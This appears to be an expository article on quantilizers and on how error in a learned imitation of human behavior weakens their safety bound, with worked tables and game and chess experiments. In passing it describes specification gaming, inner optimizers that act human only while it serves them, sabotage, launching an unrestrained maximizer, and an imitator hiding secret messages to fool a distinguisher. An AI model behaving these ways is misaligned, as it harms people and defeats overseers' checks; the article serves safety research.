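# The fidelity gap between true human behavior and a learned imitation model

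## What a quantilizer promises, and where the copy of human behavior comes in

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an AI agent that limits how far the agent can stray from ordinary human behavior. The usual formal model of an agent picks whichever action scores highest on some measure of success. A quantilizer ranks the actions that a person might take in the same situation, keeps the best-scoring fraction (the top tenth, say) and picks one at random. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, set out the idea in 2015 and presented it at a workshop in 2016. Its main attraction is a short theorem that the expected harm from a quantilizer is at most a fixed multiple of the expected harm from the humans themselves.

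To apply the theorem to humans, an engineer needs the probability that they would take each action, and nobody has those probabilities. Engineers can instead train a model on records of what people did. The model will differ from the people, and the difference is hardest to detect on actions so rare that the records barely contain them. This difference is the fidelity gap, and the theorem's value in a real machine depends on how large the gap is. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page on an online forum, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design, and the missing probabilities are one good reason to agree. However, engineers can easily build a close relative that draws many answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score.

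### Why maximizing an incomplete score is risky

Designers can rarely write down everything they care about, so they use a proxy utility, U, such as points in a game or profit in a trading account. The cost c(a) of an action a is the harm that U leaves out, and it is never negative. An agent that maximizes U ignores c, and when it has many actions to choose from, the top-scoring one is often strange. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming* (Carey, 2019) collects examples from machine-learning experiments. A program that learned to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners got its best score by driving in a small circle through a single boost, and never completed the race. Simulated creatures selected for walking speed grew large legs and fell over.

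*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) gives a general reason to expect this. It models a world with several attributes that people value, and a proxy that rises with some of them and ignores the rest. If optimizing the proxy settles anywhere, it settles where every ignored attribute is at its minimum, because shifting resources from an ignored attribute to a counted one always raises the score. Counting every attribute can still lead to a bad outcome. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) looks at proxies that include everything people value but trade it off at the wrong rates, for example by weighting b twice as heavily as a when people want the reverse. Optimizing some proxy of this kind leads to a state people would consider a catastrophe if, and only if, such a state exists among those where one attribute can rise only if another falls.

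Both results concern an agent that optimizes as hard as it can. Taylor's proposal is to optimize less.

### The quantilizer and its cost bound

The human policy, p, gives the true probability that the demonstrating humans would take each action. Here it is the base distribution, which supplies the candidate actions. A q-quantilizer, with q between 0 and 1, sorts the actions from highest to lowest U and goes down the list until their probabilities under p add up to q. It then draws an action from that set in proportion to those probabilities. At q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the humans. As q shrinks toward 0, its choice approaches the highest-scoring action that humans ever take.

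MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of Taylor's work, has the example of an agent whose task is to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. With invented numbers, a trader's options might look like this:

| Action | Human probability p(a) | Proxy score U(a), profit | Hidden cost c(a) | Probability under a 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a false rumor that crashes the market, and trade on it | 0.001 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
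| Place one large bet with borrowed money | 0.019 | 40 | 20 | 0.19 |
| Buy shares in a company after careful research | 0.080 | 20 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Buy an index fund | 0.400 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in cash | 0.300 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sell in a panic | 0.200 | −5 | 2 | 0 |

A maximizer starts the rumor every time, for a profit of 100 and a cost of 1,000. The human probabilities of the top three actions add up to exactly 0.1, so the quantilizer chooses among those three, each ten times as often as a human would. Its expected profit is 24.6, compared with 5.26 for the human, but its expected cost is 14.6, nearly eight times the human's 1.86. The rumor accounts for 10 of that 14.6, even though the quantilizer starts it only one time in a hundred.

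The general bound takes three lines. Write Q(a) for the quantilizer's probability of taking action a.

1. For every action, Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q, because the agent multiplies the probabilities it keeps by 1/q and sets the others to zero. (If the cut falls in the middle of an action, that action gets only what is left over, which is less.)
2. Since c(a) is never negative, Q(a)c(a) ≤ p(a)c(a)/q.
3. Adding up over all actions, Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(a)c(a).

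So a 0.1-quantilizer has an expected cost at most 10 times that of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The proof assumes only that c is never negative, so designers don't need to know what they left out of the score, which is the purpose of the method. If an agent gives some action more probability than p(a)/q, that action might carry all the hidden cost, and the bound fails. Among agents that stay within this limit, the quantilizer scores highest because it gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows. Taylor showed, and Carey restates, that an agent has no guarantee at all if it gives any probability to an action that humans never take.

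The bound depends on the sign of c. Carey proves that if the unrecorded part of an action's value can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, no quantilizer with q strictly between 0 and 1 has a guarantee; only plain imitation does. In that case, human behavior might be acceptable on average because large hidden benefits offset large hidden harms, and a quantilizer could keep the harms while dropping the benefits. The bound also covers only one choice at a time. Two successive choices allow a factor of 1/q each, so the expected harm from a harmful combination can grow by a factor of 1/q².

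A bound that is a multiple of the humans' expected loss is reassuring only if that loss is small. Carey explicitly assumes that the demonstrators' behavior gets right whatever the designers leave out of the score, up to a limited expected loss. From here on, we assume that the humans are safe enough to copy, which leaves the question of how faithfully a model copies them.

### Learning the human policy

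Counting how often people do each thing gives p only in very small worlds. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, explain why counting fails for language. However large a sample we collect, speakers keep producing new sentences. One of their invented sentences describes a pond filled with Diet Coke in a Montreal park, and another is a string of half-words. Probably neither has ever occurred in English, so counting assigns both a probability of zero, but most people would agree that the first is far more probable.

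The alternative is to train an imitator, p̂, that generalizes from the records. In behavior cloning, which *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (2023) credits to Pomerleau (1989), engineers collect pairs of a situation and the action a human took in it. They then adjust the model to lower the average of −log p̂(a) over those pairs, which is small when the model gives high probability to the actions the humans took. Language models learn in the same way, with the text so far as the situation and the next token (a word or a piece of one) as the action.

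Lowering this loss amounts to lowering a particular measure of distance between p and p̂, the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖p̂) = Σ p(a) log [p(a)/p̂(a)]

The average loss equals this divergence plus the entropy of p, which measures how unpredictable the humans themselves are. Training cannot change that entropy. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) proves the same identity for whole sequences of tokens. Engineers can estimate the sum but not its two parts, so a given loss could mean an excellent copy of unpredictable people or a poor copy of predictable ones. The measured loss is therefore only an upper limit on the divergence, as *The Coverage Principle* (2025) notes.

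If the quantilizer is built on p̂ instead of p, the same three-line proof shows that the agent's expected cost is at most 1/q times the *imitator's* expected cost. It doesn't yet give a bound in terms of the humans' expected cost. In the trading example, if the imitator gives the rumor a probability of one in a hundred instead of one in a thousand, the 0.1-quantilizer starts it one time in ten. Carey acknowledges this problem before reporting experiments with quantilizers that had access to samples of human play but not to the distribution behind them.

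A copy can fail in three ways. It can misestimate the probabilities of rare human actions. It can give noticeable probability to spurious actions, which humans would never or almost never take. Or it can contain an inner optimizer, a process inside the trained model that searches for actions that serve some goal. Such a process may act like a human only while doing so serves that goal.

### Two directions of error

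For the cost bound, the most direct measure of a copy's quality is the likelihood ratio R, the largest value of p̂(a)/p(a) over all actions. R is the largest factor by which the imitator overstates the probability of any human action. Training lowers forward KL, which can be small even when R is large. Forward KL can also differ greatly from the reverse divergence KL(p̂‖p), which swaps the human and the copy in the formula above.

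The table covers a situation with only two actions, doing a job and sabotaging it. It shows both divergences, computed with natural logarithms, for four pairs of human and imitator.

| Human probability of sabotage | Imitator's probability of sabotage | Forward KL(p‖p̂) | Reverse KL(p̂‖p) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.036 | 0.0095 | 1.01 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.0095 | 0.036 | 100 |
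| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.010 | 0.15 | 10 million |
| never | 1 in 100 | 0.010 | infinite | infinite |

Forward KL averages over what humans do, so it rises when the imitator misses something humans do and barely changes when the imitator adds something humans rarely or never do. An imitator that misses most real sabotage (the top row) has a forward KL nearly four times that of an imitator that overstates sabotage a hundredfold, though the second error is much worse for safety. Further down the table, as the humans become more trustworthy, R grows without bound while forward KL stays at about 0.01.

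The bottom row is essentially a proof by Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They use a two-outcome coin to show that forward KL can be arbitrarily small while reverse KL is infinite, and they observe that a small forward KL is typically all one can expect from training an imitator. They also argue that even an ideal learner has to give spurious actions some probability in a new kind of situation, because it does not know enough to rule them out.

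An imitator that understates the probability of human actions can still make a quantilizer less useful. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes an AI that cannot solve Sudoku puzzles the way a person does. Its model of a person filling in the grid almost never reaches a solution, so a quantilizer that draws on the model will seldom reach one either, unless q is tiny. The post also relates the measures in the table. Reverse KL and the logarithm of R are both Rényi divergences, and the first can never exceed the second. A small R therefore guarantees a small reverse KL. But R can be large even when reverse KL is small, as the third row shows, because reverse KL is an average over what the imitator does and R is a worst case.

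Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, describe how minimizing forward KL can make a learned driver crash. The expert avoids a tree by steering left half the time and right half the time. The learner's policy is a single bell curve of fixed width, which can't represent both turns. Minimizing forward KL centers the curve between them, so the learner hits the tree. Minimizing reverse KL makes the learner steer to one side. The crash is partly due to the bell curve, since a more flexible model could learn both turns.

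Reverse KL is difficult to use for training imitators because the formula needs p(a) for actions that the imitator proposes, and the records contain only actions that humans took. Ke and colleagues offer two ways around this. One is to train a second network to distinguish human behavior from the imitator's and use its outputs to estimate the divergence. This gives only a lower bound on the true divergence, while a safety guarantee needs an upper bound. The other is to keep a human expert available to answer questions about the situations the imitator encounters.

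More flexible models also make both kinds of error, at least when they are small. LeBrun and colleagues trained a GPT-2-medium model on 1.5 million sentences of web text and treated its output as the language, so that they would know the true probabilities. They then trained new models on a million samples from it and tested them on 500,000 more. The new models gave too little probability to genuine sequences, especially rare ones, and too much to ill-formed sequences made by corrupting real ones. More training data reduced the shortfall on genuine sequences but didn't remove it. These models are tiny by the standards of 2026, so the size of the errors may not carry over to current systems. But several of the new models had the same architecture as the model they were copying, an advantage that no imitator of humans has.

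## How much copying error the cost bound can absorb

The cost bound needs one more step to cover a quantilizer that draws its actions from an imitator. The agent's expected cost is at most 1/q times the imitator's. Since p̂(a) is never more than R·p(a), the imitator's expected cost is in turn at most R times the humans'. Together these give

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (R/q) × expected cost of the humans.

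The factors that copying error and selection contribute to the cost bound therefore multiply. When R is 10, a 0.1-quantilizer built on the imitator has the same cost bound as a 0.01-quantilizer built on the true human policy. In the trading example, suppose the imitator is ten times as likely as the human to choose the false rumor, and correspondingly less likely to choose the index fund. The 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost then rises from 14.6 to 104.5, within the bound of 186, which is 100 times the human's expected cost of 1.86.

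Designers who knew R could compensate by selecting less. If they can tolerate 1,000 times the humans' expected cost, a perfect copy lets them set q at 0.001, and an R of 10 lets them set it at 0.01. At an R of 1,000 they have no room left to select at all, and can only imitate. (Over a series of actions the ratios multiply, so R can use up any tolerance quickly.)

The bound is often pessimistic because R covers every action, including harmless ones. If the imitator exaggerates how often traders sell in a panic, the quantilizer discards those sales because they score badly. But designers use a quantilizer because they don't know which actions have hidden costs, so they can't tell which high-scoring actions are safe to exaggerate.

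### Why the largest ratio matters

Taylor's proof that quantilizers are optimal also shows why R is the right measure when designers know nothing about the costs. An adversary could look at the agent's probabilities, S(a), and then choose any hidden costs that make the humans' expected cost equal 1. It would find the action a* with the largest ratio S(a)/p(a), give it a cost of 1/p(a*), and give every other action a cost of 0. The humans' expected cost would then be p(a*) × 1/p(a*) = 1, as required, and the agent's would be S(a*)/p(a*), the largest ratio.

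So an agent's guarantee relative to the humans is exactly its largest ratio. For an agent that only imitates, S is p̂ and the guarantee is R. For a quantilizer based on p̂, the guarantee reaches the full R/q if the quantilizer keeps the action whose probability the imitator overstates most.

This is also why the guarantee fails if the imitator gives any nonzero probability to an action that humans never take. The adversary can assign that action any cost without raising the humans' expected cost. Suppose the imitator gives such an action a probability of one in a trillion. A 0.001-quantilizer may then take it one time in a billion, so a cost of 10¹⁸ would bring the agent's expected cost to a billion.

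Carey also considers agents that add an imitation score to an optimization score and choose the action with the highest total. When actions form a continuum, as steering angles do, humans take any exact action with probability zero. Carey concludes that an agent that settles on one action has no cost guarantee, however much weight its designers give to resembling humans. A quantilizer avoids this problem by choosing its action at random.

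Taken literally, the R/q bound is useless for an ordinary language model. Neural networks usually compute probabilities with a function that never returns exactly zero, so the model gives some probability to every possible string of text. If there is one string that no human would write, R is infinite. Perhaps no such string exists, since people sometimes hit keys at random, but R would still be extremely large.

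Real costs don't come from an adversary. Designers who are willing to assume something about them, such as a limit on the harm any one action can do, can get a guarantee from a weaker measure of copying error.

### An action that humans take once in a billion times

An old objection to agents that aim only to do fairly well is that they could easily do so by building a maximizer. MIRI's answer, in its announcement, is that a quantilizer will avoid delegating to a maximizer if doing so is very unlikely under its base distribution. That answer depends on how accurately the imitator copies human behavior. Suppose the humans would write and launch an unrestrained maximizer of U with probability p = 10⁻⁹, but the imitator gives this action probability p̂ = 10⁻⁵. The launch is a disaster, and it has the highest proxy score of any action.

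A careful learner could easily make an error of this size. Suppose engineers train the imitator on 100,000 records, none of which contains a launch. If the true rate were one in 100,000, the records would still have a 37% chance of containing no launches, so the engineers could hardly use them to distinguish that rate from one in a billion. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of something that has not happened in n trials as 1/(n + 2), which here gives about 10⁻⁵ for a launch.

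The training loss also discourages an estimate of zero. *The Coverage Principle* gives the example of a coin that rarely comes up heads. With too few tosses, there is a good chance the records contain only tails. The best-fitting model then gives heads a probability of zero, which makes its forward KL infinite. To avoid an infinite loss, a learner has to leave some probability on actions it has never seen.

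The extra probability on launches is taken from the imitator's other actions, so each ordinary action becomes less likely by about one part in 100,000, and the average training loss rises by about 10⁻⁵ nats (the unit of information when logarithms are natural). Engineers would not notice this increase, because they don't know the entropy of human behavior to five decimal places.

A 0.001-quantilizer that samples from the true human policy would launch the maximizer with probability 10⁻⁹/10⁻³, or one in a million. If it sampled from the imitator instead, the probability would be 10⁻⁵/10⁻³, or one in a hundred. Over a thousand separate decisions, the quantilizer using the true policy would have about one chance in a thousand of ever launching the maximizer, while the one using the imitator would launch it about ten times.

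### What weaker measures guarantee

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the humans and the imitator give to any set of actions. Suppose it is ε, and no action costs more than C. At worst, copying error shifts a probability of ε from free actions to the most expensive ones, which adds εC to the imitator's expected cost. Writing E[c] for the humans' expected cost, the quantilizer's expected cost is then at most

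(E[c] + εC)/q.

If ε is as large as q, the second term alone equals C, which the designers already knew to be the maximum cost. The total variation ε therefore has to be much smaller than q for the bound to be useful. A designer who wants to pick from the top thousandth of actions needs a copy with an error well below one in a thousand.

Forward KL also limits spurious actions, meaning actions that humans never take. If the imitator gives these a total probability of δ, only 1 − δ is left for everything humans do, so the forward KL is at least −log(1 − δ). A forward KL of ε therefore caps δ at 1 − exp(−ε), which is about ε when ε is small. After quantilizing, the chance of a spurious action is at most about ε/q.

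A similar calculation covers actions that humans do take but that the imitator overstates at least tenfold. The imitator's total probability for such actions, including the spurious ones, is at most about 1.5ε. The other actions cost the imitator at most ten times what they cost the humans. With costs capped at C, the quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most

(10·E[c] + 1.5εC)/q.

When ε is 10⁻⁵ and q is 10⁻³, as in the maximizer example, the cost bound is 10,000 times the humans' expected cost plus 1.5% of the worst possible cost.

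Reaching a forward KL of 10⁻⁵ is hard when the action is a long piece of text. *The Coverage Principle* proves that, even for a model with a single adjustable parameter, any learning method of the usual kind has some true distribution on which the forward KL is at least H/(4n) with a probability of one in four. Here H is the length of the text in tokens and n is the number of training examples. To rule out a forward KL above 10⁻⁵ for answers of 1,000 tokens, engineers would need at least 25 million example answers. They also couldn't check that they had succeeded unless the demonstrator was another model whose probabilities they could read.

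Reverse KL can be small even when R is enormous, because it averages the *logarithm* of the ratio, and logarithms grow slowly. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) reaches a related conclusion about agents trained with a reverse KL penalty. If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, so that larger overestimates become rarer only slowly, the penalty doesn't stop the agent from exploiting them. The agent can put a little probability on an extreme action, which raises its expected proxy reward a lot but adds little to the divergence.

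Between reverse KL and R lies the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(p̂‖p) = Σ p̂(a)²/p(a) − 1

This is 1 less than the average of the ratio itself, without the logarithm, over the actions that the imitator takes. The next table fixes each of the five measures at its value in the maximizer example and shows the largest chance of a launch that this value allows a 0.001-quantilizer. In the last column, the humans are a million times more careful.

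| Measure | Value in the example | Largest chance of a launch if humans launch once in 10⁹ | Largest chance if humans launch once in 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.00001 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Forward KL | 0.00001 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Reverse KL | 0.000082 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 260 |
| Chi-squared | 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Likelihood ratio R | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million |

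With a bound on total variation or forward KL, the humans' extra care doesn't improve the guarantee. This is a serious problem for quantilizers, whose appeal is that they inherit the safety of the people they copy. With a bound on R, the guarantee improves by the full factor of a million. With a bound on chi-squared it improves by the square root of that, a factor of a thousand, and with a bound on reverse KL by a factor of less than three.

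### Chi-squared as a compromise

Several recent papers recommend chi-squared as a replacement for KL. They mostly study the distance between an agent and the model it started from, where KL penalties are standard, but the inequalities hold for any pair of distributions. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, consider a language model whose answers a second model scores, with some error. They use the fact that a policy's average error is at most about the square root of (1 + χ²) times the mean squared error on the original model's answers. With the hidden cost in place of the error, the same inequality (a form of Cauchy–Schwarz) gives

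expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ √((1 + χ²) · E[c²]) / q,

where E[c²] is the humans' mean *squared* cost. No cap on cost is necessary, but the square gives rare disasters a lot of weight. If launching the maximizer costs a million, the humans' expected cost from launches is only 0.001, while the square root of their mean squared cost is about 32. The bound on the imitator's expected cost is then about 33, and the true figure is 10.

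This improves on R because a few extreme ratios need not make the average large. Huang and colleagues point out that the largest ratio between two policies can be exponentially large while the average ratio stays modest. But chi-squared, like R, is still infinite when there are truly spurious actions, for which p(a) is zero and p̂(a) is not.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a different assumption about the proxy. They suppose that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r on the behavior of a base policy. They then prove that, measured in standard deviations, the agent's true improvement over the base policy is at least

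(1/r) × [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²)·χ²)].

With a correlation of 0.8, a chi-squared of 1 and a proxy improvement of one standard deviation, the true reward improves by at least half a standard deviation. If chi-squared rises to 4, this lower bound becomes slightly negative. A KL penalty has no such theorem in the paper's setting. The paper attributes the difference to how the penalties grow as an action becomes less typical of the base policy: the KL penalty grows linearly in the log-ratio, and the chi-squared penalty grows exponentially.

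Chi-squared's advantage over KL in their experiments is smaller than the theory might suggest. In one experiment, they trained a language model to raise its score on a small reward model and used a larger one as a stand-in for the true reward. The original language model scored 16.4 on the larger reward model. Training without a penalty lowered that score to 9.2, while a KL penalty raised it to 16.8 and a chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.9. Chi-squared did clearly better in a toy world where a robot waters tomatoes, but KL gave the best result in a simulated pandemic. In all five environments, using a penalty made far more difference than the choice of penalty.

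Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove that a KL penalty is too weak to stop a language model from overfitting to an inaccurate reward model, and that a chi-squared penalty is strong enough. This result and the one in *Correlated Proxies* concern the gap between the agent and the model it started from. Engineers know both sets of probabilities, so they can measure that gap and penalize any divergence they choose. A quantilizer already limits it to a largest likelihood ratio of 1/q. Engineers can't measure the gap between the imitator and the humans in the same way, because p(a) is unknown, and a chi-squared penalty on the agent doesn't reduce it. The likelihood ratios for the two gaps can be multiplied to get the ratio between the agent and the humans, but KL divergences have no comparable rule.

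### Leaving actions out and putting them in

Omitting actions that humans take loosens the cost bound less than adding actions they don't take, even when the omissions are extreme. Suppose an imitator never takes the actions that humans take 90% of the time, but reproduces the rest in the right proportions. Its forward KL is infinite, but its R is only 10, because each remaining action is ten times as likely as it should be.

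This imitator may be of little use, though, if the missing nine-tenths include all the best ideas. *The Coverage Principle* is mainly about this kind of loss. It defines a model's coverage profile as the chance that an action drawn from the true distribution is at least N times less likely under the model. It proves that drawing about N samples and keeping the best one works if and only if this chance is small. The chance is at most KL/log(N/e), where KL is the forward KL and e is the base of natural logarithms. With a forward KL of 0.01, at most about 0.3% of human behavior can be at least 100 times too rare in the model.

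That limit can be loose. In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, *The Coverage Principle* found that KL improved steadily during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and that for large N, coverage predicted success better than KL did.

A model can have good coverage and still behave very badly. Suppose an imitator produces dangerous nonsense half the time and copies humans perfectly the other half. Its coverage is excellent, because it understates the probability of each human action by only a factor of two. An engineer who can reliably recognize good answers can compensate by drawing twice as many samples. A quantilizer, however, selects using only the proxy, and if the nonsense scores higher than anything humans do, any quantilizer with q at or below one half will produce nothing else. Results about coverage therefore show that a model can be useful to someone with a trustworthy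 test of success, which designers who resort to quantilizers lack.

Later training can also make a model leave things out. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with a KL penalty that ties the model to its starting point. To get the model within ε of the best possible reward, engineers have to make the penalty very weak, roughly proportional to ε. The paper proves that the probability of the best responses can fall exponentially before such a penalty significantly counteracts the drop. The proof assumes exact gradients and a separate parameter for every response, so sampling noise does not cause the drop.

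An imitator's probabilities must add up to 1, so if it makes some actions less likely than a human would, it must make others more likely. The exception is an imitator that can leave some probability unassigned and, for example, ask a human what to do in those cases.

### Imitators that cannot do the task the human's way

So far the imitator has been wrong about what humans do. It may also be unable to do it, like the AI that cannot solve Sudoku puzzles the way a person does. Taylor used that example to examine a family of agents that includes the quantilizer. Each agent chooses its distribution P over actions to maximize the expected score minus a constant γ times the Rényi divergence from the base distribution:

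D_α(P‖p̂) = 1/(α − 1) · log E[(P(a)/p̂(a))^(α−1)]

The average is over actions drawn from P, and α sets how much the largest ratios count. As α approaches 1, the formula becomes KL(P‖p̂), and the best P is proportional to p̂(a)·exp(U(a)/γ), the same form as the optimal policy in reinforcement learning of language models with a KL penalty. At α = 2, the formula is log(1 + χ²). As α goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio, and the agent is a quantilizer.

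Suppose the AI's model of the person solves a Sudoku puzzle once in a trillion attempts. A 0.001-quantilizer then solves it once in a billion. An agent with α near 1 can solve it every time at a divergence of log(10¹²), or about 28 nats, from the model, which it will accept if γ is small enough. It has no particular reason to solve the puzzle as a human would, but for Sudoku this is harmless. In the maximizer example, the same ability to overcome the imitator's incompetence would let the agent abandon the imitator's caution and launch the maximizer every time, at a divergence of about 12 nats from the imitator, or 21 from the humans.

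Engineers would at least like to know when an imitator is incompetent. *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, a page on Arbital, an archived website about AI alignment, compares two ways of training one. The first, used in behavior cloning, scores the imitator by log-probability. A low score doesn't reveal incompetence, because it might only mean that people fill in the grid unpredictably. The second trains another model, a distinguisher, to tell the imitator's answers from human ones. The distinguisher can check whether a puzzle is solved, so it catches this imitator at once. But in another of the page's examples, an imitator produces photos of cat drawings with secret messages hidden in them, which no human would have put there. If the distinguisher can't find the messages, the imitator passes, a weakness that log-probability scoring doesn't have.

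Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues in Arbital's *Against mimicry* that when an imitator lacks a human's abilities, its most faithful imitation can be the worst one. In his example, a human stacks blocks in about three seconds 95% of the time and knocks the pile over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the human does. By several natural standards, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time. Always failing gives an R of 1/0.05, or 20, while stacking the blocks slowly gives an infinite R because the human never does that.

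The robot that always fails exactly meets the cost bound. If a collapsed pile costs 1, the human's expected cost is 0.05 and the robot's is 1, which is 20 times as much. Christiano concludes that imitation doesn't really guarantee that an agent "won't do anything I wouldn't do", and that people wouldn't want such a guarantee, since they would like to see a slow, successful stack.

Designers could avoid the problem by describing actions more coarsely. If they count only whether the blocks end up stacked, the human succeeds 95% of the time, a slow robot that always succeeds has an R of about 1.05, and the bound is nearly perfect. This is legitimate as long as the hidden cost is the same for fast and slow stacking. But checking that condition requires some knowledge of the hidden cost, and the quantilizer was attractive because it didn't require any. The assumption is easy to accept for blocks,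 but it would be much harder to say which differences from human behavior are harmless when the task involves a company's finances or a large computer program.

In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano suggests changing the human's behavior instead of improving the copy. Hugh, a human, and Arthur, an AI learning the task, each try to pass for the other, while Eva, another AI, tries to tell their work apart. Hugh must still always complete the task. In the blocks example, Hugh would learn to take ten seconds, and Arthur could then copy him.

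Nobody in this game rewards Arthur for results in the outside world, which Christiano thinks makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. Hugh is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so if Eva can recognize a catastrophe, she can attribute it to Arthur, and Arthur learns to avoid it. This protection depends on Eva's judgment, and she might miss an action with a hidden message or a delayed effect. Hugh also has to understand what lets Eva tell him apart from Arthur, which may require her to explain her decisions.

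The method can teach Arthur only what he and Hugh can both do in the same way, and that may be much less than either can do alone. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, Arthur will not learn to move at all.

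## Game-playing agents built on copies of human play

Games are convenient for studying copying error because players leave detailed records, mistakes harm nobody, and researchers can usually measure the objective that the designer of a real-world system would have failed to write down. Carey tested quantilizers on a few thousand recorded games. Chess researchers have worked with hundreds of millions of games. Some have built agents that search for good moves while staying close to a model of human play.

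### Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations

Carey changed the scoring of three standard tasks so that the proxy the agent received differed from the true objective.

| Task | Proxy | True objective | Human games | What a proxy maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley | How far right the car is | Reach the finish line quickly | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
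| Hopper: move a one-legged robot | Average forward lean at the ankle | Stay up for a long time and travel far | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Score in the game | The same score, minus a penalty for time the ball spends between two bumpers | 380 | Trapped the ball between the bumpers, where it bounces indefinitely |

Carey built a quantilizer by ranking the human games by the proxy, keeping the top fraction q and training a network on those games by behavior cloning. The published results cover q values of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five random seeds, although the method description gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5. Carey compared these agents with an imitator trained on all the human games and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

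Ranking whole games has an advantage over ranking single moves because the factor of 1/q applies once per game instead of once per move. But the network also has less to learn from. At q = 0.01, it trains on about 38 games of Hopper, nine of Mountain Car and four of Video Pinball. The R/q bound treats copying error and selection as separate factors, but here stricter selection probably increases the copying error too.

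In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better on the true objective than the agents that maximized the proxy. Only the 0.01-quantilizer in Hopper clearly beat the plain imitator. The other Hopper quantilizers did about as well as the imitator, and those in Mountain Car and Video Pinball did somewhat worse.

Hopper probably succeeded largely because of its proxy. In the human games, leaning forward correlated with a better true score, so the 1% of games with the most lean also had better true scores than average.

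In theory, Video Pinball should have been the best case, because it is the only one of the three tasks that meets the cost bound's requirement that the hidden cost can't be negative. The result doesn't contradict the bound, which limits harm but doesn't promise an improvement on imitation. More worryingly, even the proxy score showed no clear trend as q fell. A faithful copy of the highest-scoring games would have scored higher, so the networks were probably not reproducing the games they learned from.

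Carey identifies two sources of error that the theory leaves out. The agents had only samples of human play, and each trained network only approximated the intended quantilizer.

The method for Hopper introduced a third difference between the agent and the human players. Players could push each of the robot's three joints forward, backward or not at all. The networks learned probabilities for these three options, but the agent applied the average push instead of sampling one. If players pushed a joint forward 60% of the time and otherwise left it alone, the agent pushed with a force of 0.6, which no player could do with the keys provided. Strictly speaking, this makes R infinite and removes the guarantee. The averaging may have done no harm, since a player can approximate a gentle push by tapping the key on and off, and Hopper gave the best result of the three. But one would need some knowledge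 of the hidden cost to judge that a push of 0.6 is as safe as a series of taps.

### Copying chess players

Chess has far better records. The free website Lichess has hosted more than a billion games and gives every player a rating. Chess engines, which play better than any human, can estimate how bad each move was. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, used these records to train Maia, a set of nine networks that predict a human's next move without looking ahead. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in a different rating band, with the bands ranging from 1100 to 1900.

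The Maia networks predicted up to 53% of human players' moves, compared with at most 46% for Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, and 41% for Stockfish, a conventional engine. Weakening an engine did not make it play more like a human. Among versions of Stockfish, the strongest were the best at predicting the moves of players at almost every level, including weak ones.

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one, trained on 9.1 billion positions, that takes both players' ratings as input. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which correctly predicts 57.1% of moves on a test set of fast games. The previous record was 55.9%, held by the model from *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024). On the same test, the original Maia gets 51.6%, Maia-2 gets 52.0%, and GPT-3.5, an old general-purpose language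 model, gets 53.7%.

Even a perfect copy would not match every human move because, as Tang and colleagues point out, the same player doesn't always choose the same move in the same position. If players choose their most common move 57% of the time, a perfect model of them scores 57%. The highest possible accuracy for chess is unknown, so move-matching accuracy, like the training loss, can't show how close a copy is to perfect.

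Some of the apparent unpredictability comes from information that the model lacks. Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, gave a small network the last 20 moves and the time left on the clock. This raised its accuracy to 55.2%, 7.6 percentage points above a version given only the position and the ratings. A player short of time is in a different situation from one with ten minutes left, even if the board is the same, and a model without clock data has to average over the two.

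Accuracy is also a poor guide to R because it depends only on the model's first choice. Two models with the same first choices get the same accuracy, even if one gives a disastrous tenth choice a thousand times more probability than the other does.

### Searching while staying close to human play

The strongest Maia network plays hundreds of rating points below the people it copies in most kinds of game, according to *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021). A likely reason is that good players calculate ahead and Maia doesn't.

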